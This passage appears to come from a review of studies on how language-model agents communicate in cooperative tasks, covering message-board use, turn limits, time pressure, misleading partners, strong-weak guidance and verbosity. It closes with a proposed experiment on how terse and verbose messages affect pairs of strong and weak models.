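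The most recent evidence concerns agents that nobody told to communicate. In an experiment by Eichhorn and colleagues, published in November 2026, five copies of a model each had to predict the outputs of eight hidden mathematical functions. Each copy could test each function on only eight inputs. All five had the same functions, so pooling their data could give them up to 40 observations of each. The instructions mentioned that a shared message board was available, but not that there were other agents or that they had the same functions.

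Here are the results for some of the 13 models. Scores run up to 1, and always predicting zero gives about 0.5.

| Model | Score without the board | Messages per run | Gain with the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.504 | 0 | +0.01 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.577 | 0 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.583 | 8.2 | 0.00 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.600 | 6.9 | +0.01 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.617 | 4.8 | +0.01 |
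| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.629 | 28.5 | +0.31 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.652 | 27.7 | +0.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.679 | 35.4 | +0.10 |

Models that did better alone generally posted more messages, with a rank correlation of about 0.84 across all 13 models. But only Argon, Sol and Astra gained much from the board. Argon gained three times as much as Astra with fewer messages, and overtook it. The study counts messages rather than measuring their length, so it doesn't show whether the successful models also wrote longer ones.

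The content and timing of the agents' posts help explain the difference. Fable's agents usually solved the problem alone and then posted a summary, which came too late to help anyone. In one closely examined Astra run, agents began sharing results after using seven of their eight tests on each function. In an Argon run with the same functions, agents asked one another to hold off on testing, waited for the first results, and then divided up the remaining inputs. Across all runs, Argon's agents told others what to do in 18% of their statements, compared with 9% or less for Sol and Astra.

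Agents also talked more when their partners had useful information. Sol agents with 16 tests per function worked in groups that shared either all their functions or none. Before reading anyone else's message, agents in both kinds of group posted about 3.5 messages per run in total. Afterwards, they posted another 31.8 messages when the functions were the same and another 7.7 when they were different. With 32 tests per function, the benefit for Sol and Astra largely disappeared, presumably because each agent already had enough data of its own.

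Eichhorn and colleagues didn't mix models, so their results don't show whether a talkative model would get a quiet one to say more. Another of their tests suggests it might not always do so. They removed the message board and left a note in a shared folder, supposedly from another agent, asking for data. Of 150 Luna agents, 149 came across the note and none replied. The agents' instructions hadn't mentioned any other agents, though, so they may have had less reason to answer than a partner told it is part of a team.

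## When saying more hurts

Partners can get more useful answers by asking questions, so a pair that can go back and forth should do better than one in which each partner sends a single message. *MT-PINGEVAL* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, February 2026) tested this with games in which each player has private information. It limited each player to 128 tokens in total and changed only the number of turns. Each player could send one message of up to 128 tokens in a 2-turn game, or eight messages of up to 16 tokens each in a 16-turn game.

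In principle, more turns should not lower scores. A player with eight short messages can split one long message into eight pieces and send them while its partner waits, so the pair has the same information as before. If the partner's early replies help the player decide what to say next, the score should go up.

### Turns that nobody uses

The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and two small models that anyone can download. Each played with a copy of itself.

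| Game | What the pair has to do | Scores from 2 to 16 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | One player describes a photograph, and the other looks for it among six | Every model did worse |
| Shapes | The same, with four abstract shapes | Every model did worse |
| Questions about images | Answer a question about two images when each player sees one | Mostly flat |
| Chess | Decide which of two positions came earlier in a game when each player sees one | Gemini without hidden reasoning improved somewhat; GPT-4o and the small models stayed near chance |
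| Shared acquaintance | Find the one person who is in both players' lists | Improved, mostly through guessing |

In the last game, the models usually proposed one person per turn until they found a match. With 16 turns, a program that named people at random did better than every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with hidden reasoning.

In the two picture games, the models' main problem was stopping early. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four of its 16 turns on the photographs, although players had instructions to keep talking until they were sure. At 16 tokens per turn, the two players together wrote at most 64 of the 256 tokens available. In one game with shapes, the first player described a "black and white geometric pattern with diagonal stripes", and the second immediately picked the wrong picture.

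These pairs failed by saying too little, so the result is evidence against short turns rather than long messages. Another test, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and the newer 3.5 Flash, comes closer to testing verbosity. The researchers kept the length of each message fixed and allowed more turns, so the total amount of text could grow. Scores in the picture games and on the image questions did not improve consistently, but 3.5 Flash did better at chess with more turns, probably because the players could describe more of the board.

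People did much better on the photographs. In an earlier study with the same sets of images, pairs of people succeeded 86–91% of the time and used about 60 words per dialogue. The comparison is rough, because the people spoke aloud, had no word limit, and tried to finish as many pictures as they could in five minutes. They also had 12 distractors instead of six, but they never had to consider whether none of the pictures matched.

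Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that people succeed with far fewer tokens, but their figures show this less clearly than the difference in success. In almost every setting, each model used fewer than 50 tokens, so a pair used fewer than 100. At about 1.3 of the models' tokens per word, the human dialogues would come to about 78 tokens.

Padding doesn't explain the models' failures either. The researchers measured how much content the dialogues packed into their words:

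lexical density = 100 × share of content words × novelty

Novelty is higher when a message uses words that the rest of the dialogue doesn't. The human dialogues had an average novelty of about 25, and the models' averaged 40 to 70. Dialogues with higher novelty were not more successful. The measure counts any new content word, whether or not it helps. In chess, the small model Gemma 3 12B wrote dense phrases such as "strong central pawn structure" and did no better than chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro counted the pieces, which is a much better clue because captured pieces don't come back.

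### Talking against a clock

In the bomb game, extra words have a direct cost, because the countdown normally runs while the models write. Parekh and colleagues tested pairs of identical models on bombs with one puzzle, once with the clock running and once with it paused during writing:

| Model | Defused, clock running | Defused, clock paused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.7% | 39.1% |
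| GPT-5.2 | 8.2% | 38.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.5% | 20.9% |
| InternVL 3.5 | 4.5% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3.5 | 7.3% | 10.9% |
| Average | 9.5% | 24.4% |

Gemini scored highest when the clock was running but came a distant third when it was paused. A test without time pressure can therefore be a poor guide to choosing a model for tasks with a deadline.

But the 15-point difference between the averages is not a measure of verbosity. The time a model takes over one turn is roughly:

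time = delay before writing starts + (reasoning tokens + message tokens) ÷ writing speed

Only message tokens count as verbosity. A model can write short messages and still lose because it runs on a slow server or reasons at length first. Parekh and colleagues turned off the models' extended reasoning because it often used more than 4,000 tokens per turn, which took about a minute. At that speed, a 60-token message takes about one second. The short reasoning they allowed, together with the action, could take up to 1,000 tokens, or 15 seconds, so the messages were probably a small part of the delay.

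With the clock paused, each of the Defuser's turns also used a fixed amount of time instead of the real time it took. Some of the gain came from having time for more clicks. In one type of puzzle, the player clicks through letters to find a password. Sonnet solved two of ten with the clock running, averaging 34 clicks, and all ten with the clock paused, averaging 44.

Extra time helped much less on harder bombs, which had three or four puzzles each. No model defused any of the ten bombs in real time. With the clock paused, Sonnet and GPT-5.2 defused one each, and the other models defused none. Ten pairs of people, who talked aloud, defused an average of 2.8 bombs in real time.

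In the games with the clock paused, both players sent messages more often when they lost by making three mistakes than when they won, perhaps because struggling pairs keep talking, as they did in the split puzzles. In those that ran out of time, the Defuser spent about twice as much of the game turning the bomb around, the Expert increasingly just waited, and neither talked more to make up for it.

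### Long arguments for a wrong answer

A long message can also do harm by persuading its reader of something false. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, April 2026) studied this using one agent that read the opinions of five others and gave the final answer. Four of the five tried to answer correctly, while the fifth argued for a wrong answer in anything from one sentence to three paragraphs. All the agents ran on the same model, either Qwen2.5 7B or Qwen2.5 14B, both small and old.

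The table shows how often the deciding agent was right. The first four rows come from BBQ, a test of social bias that asks questions about short stories. Some stories contain the answer, while for others the right response is that nobody can tell.

| Questions | 7B, one sentence | 7B, three paragraphs | 14B, one sentence | 14B, three paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, answer in the story | 77.2% | 74.0% | 81.4% | 71.9% |
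| Race, answer in the story | 85.8% | 82.7% | 91.4% | 81.2% |
| Gender, no answer in the story | 97.9% | 94.0% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Race, no answer in the story | 94.0% | 90.4% | 96.3% | 96.3% |
| Social science (MMLU-Pro) | 55.5% | 54.5% | 66.5% | 65.5% |
| Choosing a software tool | 73.8% | 72.6% | 69.3% | 68.1% |

The large drops, of about ten points, occurred only with the 14B model and only when the story contained the answer. The drops on social science amounted to two questions out of 200.

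Ko and colleagues suggest that the larger model may be more vulnerable to long misinformation, but it resisted misinformation on the other stories, which points to a narrower explanation. In one example, the long argument claimed that the story didn't give enough information, and the deciding agent accepted this although the story clearly gave the answer. The 14B model may be easy to persuade that a story lacks enough information. If so, a long argument would do little damage where "not enough information" is already the correct answer.

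The paper also says that verbosity alone can override the facts. The experiment can't establish this, because longer arguments also contain more reasons. On BBQ, the 14B model's arguments grew from about 50 to about 255 words. A fairer test would pad a one-sentence argument with repetition and compare it with an equally long argument that adds new reasons.

The researchers also varied the strength of the misleading agents, this time using three of them. The deciding agent, on the 14B model, got 69.4% of the BBQ questions right against misleading agents on the same model and 78.9% against agents on the 7B model. The stronger model's arguments were typically less than ten words longer, so length probably explains little of this difference. A strong partner's mistakes may therefore mislead a weak model more than a weak partner's mistakes mislead a strong one. But the study varied length and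 strength in separate experiments, so it doesn't show whether a strong model gains more than a weak one from arguing at length.

Even an honest message can replace a right answer with a wrong one. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, published in September 2026, compares models' answers with and without a message from another agent. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) reports that, depending on the model and the benchmark, the message spoiled between 1.5% and 32% of the answers that the model had got right alone. Messages also corrected many errors, however. Adding up the results for three of the models over four benchmarks gives these totals, out of 630 questions:

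| Model receiving the message | Right alone | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers corrected | Right with the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 361 | 43 | 74 | 392 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 388 | 50 | 72 | 410 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 455 | 76 | 27 | 406 |

The messages helped the two weaker receivers and hurt the strongest, Kimi, and all three ended up with similar scores. Some of the changes are due to chance, because a model doesn't always give the same answer twice. Kimi also had more right answers to lose, but it lost a larger share of them than GPT-4o mini did (17% against 12%). Reading everything a partner sends can lower a strong model's score towards that of weaker models. The paper doesn't recommend cutting off the messages, because that would also remove the corrections.

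### Guidance that the weaker partner can't use

A correct message can still fail because its reader can't use it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Guided Collaboration in Heterogeneous LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that this is a common problem when a strong model guides a weak one. They compared a pair of strong models, a pair of weak models and a mixed pair on GSM8K (school mathematics), MBPP (short Python programs) and CVRP (planning routes for delivery vehicles with limited capacity). They report that the mixed pair did worse than the weak pair on some tasks.

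The proposed explanation is that a strong model overloads a weak one with a long, complex chain of reasoning, and the weak model ignores parts of it, simplifies it or misreads it. Two weak models avoid this because each writes at a level the other can follow.

The paper illustrates this with an odd example. In a problem about an area, two strong models find the correct answer, 40, while the mixed pair answers 25 and the two weak models answer 64. The paper counts 64 as a better result than 25, although it is further from 40.

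The proposed remedy adjusts the guidance to how well the weak model seems to understand. The system estimates this from the entropy, or uncertainty, of the weak model's responses:

*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>*i*</sub>

Here *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability of the *i*th possible outcome. The entropy is 2 bits if a model is equally likely to give any of four answers, and 0 if it always gives the same one. The system applies this idea to the expression, uncertainty, structure, coherence and relevance of a response. It then chooses light, moderate or intensive guidance, and adjusts the thresholds between these levels as the work goes on. It also stores successful collaborations and retrieves them for similar problems. The researchers report consistent improvements on all three benchmarks.

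Entropy is an imperfect sign of understanding, because a model that confidently misunderstands an instruction can give the same wrong answer every time. The other four features may catch some of these cases, but a fluent and relevant response can also be wrong.

The study doesn't isolate length. Guidance from a strong model differs from a weak model's in length, difficulty, vocabulary and the number of steps it assumes, and any of these could cause confusion. The three levels of guidance also change several of these at once. If a confused model does better with intensive guidance, which presumably contains more text, then the amount of text alone doesn't explain its confusion.

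Other experiments only partly support the overload argument. InternVL did slightly worse with strong Experts in the bomb game, but its failed clicks limited it whichever model advised it. In the maze experiment, all 16 clearly unequal pairs did better than two copies of the weaker model, so a strong partner's messages can't usually be so overwhelming that a second weak model would help more.

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 nano solved more than 85% of their mazes when it saw the whole maze, but agents exchanging unrestricted messages almost never succeeded. Exchanging only probabilities could work better. In the connector problem, by contrast, probabilities left out the facts that mattered. A short, fixed format may help when agents write long or noisy messages, if it can hold what the partner needs. The comparison doesn't show whether the unrestricted messages failed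 because they were too long to use, left out important squares or described them wrongly.

### Long descriptions and no shorthand

People who repeatedly talk about the same things save words by inventing names for them. A player might first describe a shape at length and later call it "the batman". Psychologists call two partners' agreement to use such a name a conceptual pact.

In June 2026, Wang, Mishra and colleagues looked for this in pairs of GPT-5 agents (*Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*). One player had to tell the other which of 20 coloured shapes was the target, and the players swapped roles after each success. The researchers compared 45 pairs of agents with recordings of 42 pairs of people playing the same game.

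| | GPT-5 pairs | Human pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds that succeeded | 95.03% | 99.79% |
| Average length of a turn | About 59 tokens | About 7 tokens |
| Turns per success, first 20 rounds | 2.03 | 3.93 |
| Turns per success, whole session | 2.03 | 2.56 |

People started with more back-and-forth and then needed less of it. Near the end of a session, they used about 30% as many content words per round as at the start, while the agents still used about 90%. Overall, the agents averaged about 129 words per round and the people about 21, based on each group's total words divided by its rounds.

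The agents repeated each other's words a great deal, but this isn't evidence of a pact. The researchers matched rounds from different pairs that described the same shape at a similar point in the game. Human partners shared far more vocabulary than these artificially matched players did. For the agents, about 98% of turns contained shared vocabulary whether the partners were real or artificially matched, because GPT-5 tends to describe a given shape the same way to anyone. One description was "lime-green three-pronged crown sitting on a wide, low rectangle with a notch".

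This verbosity was wasteful, but it isn't clear that it caused errors. From the start, long descriptions let the agents finish in about two turns, but their success rate fell from 96.3% in the first 20 rounds to about 92% afterwards. The growing conversation may have made the task harder, but the researchers didn't test this by shortening it.

The agents also had little reason to be brief. Nobody penalized them for long descriptions or told them to reuse names, and the researchers chose a medium-verbosity setting because it gave the best results in a trial. The agents' sessions ended as soon as a player gave away the target's label, so the agents described each shape only 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 for people. However, people were already using shorter descriptions the second time they described a shape.

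Long messages can also be a symptom of trouble rather than its cause. *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (Zhang, Das and Zhang, 2024) was an early test of this idea on 14 models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3. It asked questions whose answers were at most three tokens long, told the models to be as concise as possible, and counted any longer response as verbose. GPT-4 was verbose in 50.4% of its responses. The extra words repeated the question, listed several possible answers, or added vague or unnecessary detail.

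Verbose responses were less accurate than concise ones. On questions about research papers, they contained 27.6 percentage points less of the correct answer. The models were also more uncertain when they gave verbose responses, much as people hesitate when they don't know an answer. Zhang and colleagues called this behaviour verbosity compensation.

They then treated a long response from a weak model as a warning sign, discarding it and asking a stronger model instead. On the research papers, this cut the share of verbose responses from 63.8% for the weak model, Mistral, to 16.2%. A strong partner could likewise recheck a fact when a short question gets a rambling reply. These models are old, though, and the rule only makes sense for questions with very short answers, since a long reply to a request for half a map may just be complete.

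### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that has strong and weak partners each write both tersely and verbosely, then compares every combination. Existing data can't replace that experiment, because models differ in verbosity as well as ability. Partners also adapt to each other's message length, so changing the partner changes the length. The maze messages that Davidson and colleagues collected were short, with medians below 100 tokens, so they provide little evidence about the effect of very long ones.

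The closest design is in *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (October 2026). One agent sees more of the task and sends a message of limited length to another agent, which has to act. The paper defines a message's value as the improvement in the receiver's next decision minus the burden of interpreting the message. To separate the two agents' contributions, the researchers replayed fixed messages and swapped one sender for another. In the paper's theory, a stronger sender becomes useful only when the burden on the receiver is above a certain level, assuming that the stronger sender's advantage changes direction only once as the burden grows. The experiment varies the sender, but it doesn't compare terse and verbose versions of the same content across strong and weak partners.

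A suitable experiment could use the split mazes:

1. Choose two models with very different self-play scores, and test two strong copies, two weak copies and a mixed pair.
2. Set each partner's style separately. The mixed pair would play with both partners terse, both verbose, only the strong one verbose, and only the weak one verbose.
3. Keep the facts the same. A separate model could rewrite each message to the required length, and a program could check that it still described the same squares in the same way.
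4. Use two kinds of long message, one that repeats the facts and one that adds reasons and checks.
5. Keep hidden reasoning and the number of turns the same, use both speaking orders, and pause any clock.
6. Replay the same saved messages to a strong and a weak receiver, to separate how well one partner writes from how well the other reads.

The last step would also help tell apart the failures that Chu and Shen distinguish, because if a receiver fails with a complete message, the cause can't be something the sender left out.

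The self-play scores need to come from pairs that use the same style as the mixed pair. Suppose that longer messages raise the mixed pair's score from 0.60 to 0.65 and the strong pair's from 0.80 to 0.90, while the weak pair stays at 0.40. The mixed pair still closes only half the gap between the weak and strong pairs, so the strong model carries its partner no better than before.

The experiment would also need many more games than most studies have run. Testing whether verbosity hurts a mixed pair more than a strong pair means comparing two differences, which involves four success rates. If each rate is near 50% and comes from *n* independent games, the standard error of the comparison is √(4 × 0.25 ÷ *n*), or 1 ÷ √*n*. With 110 games, as in the bomb experiment, this is about 9.5 percentage points. Detecting a ten-point effect 80% of the time would take nearly 800 games for each combination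 of pair and verbosity level, though using the same mazes throughout could reduce the number.

If overload is the main problem, shortening the strong partner's messages should help a weak receiver and make little difference to a strong one. If instead the main problem is that the weak partner leaves out facts, the strong partner's style should matter less, and the pair should do better when the weak partner has to describe its half of the map in full.
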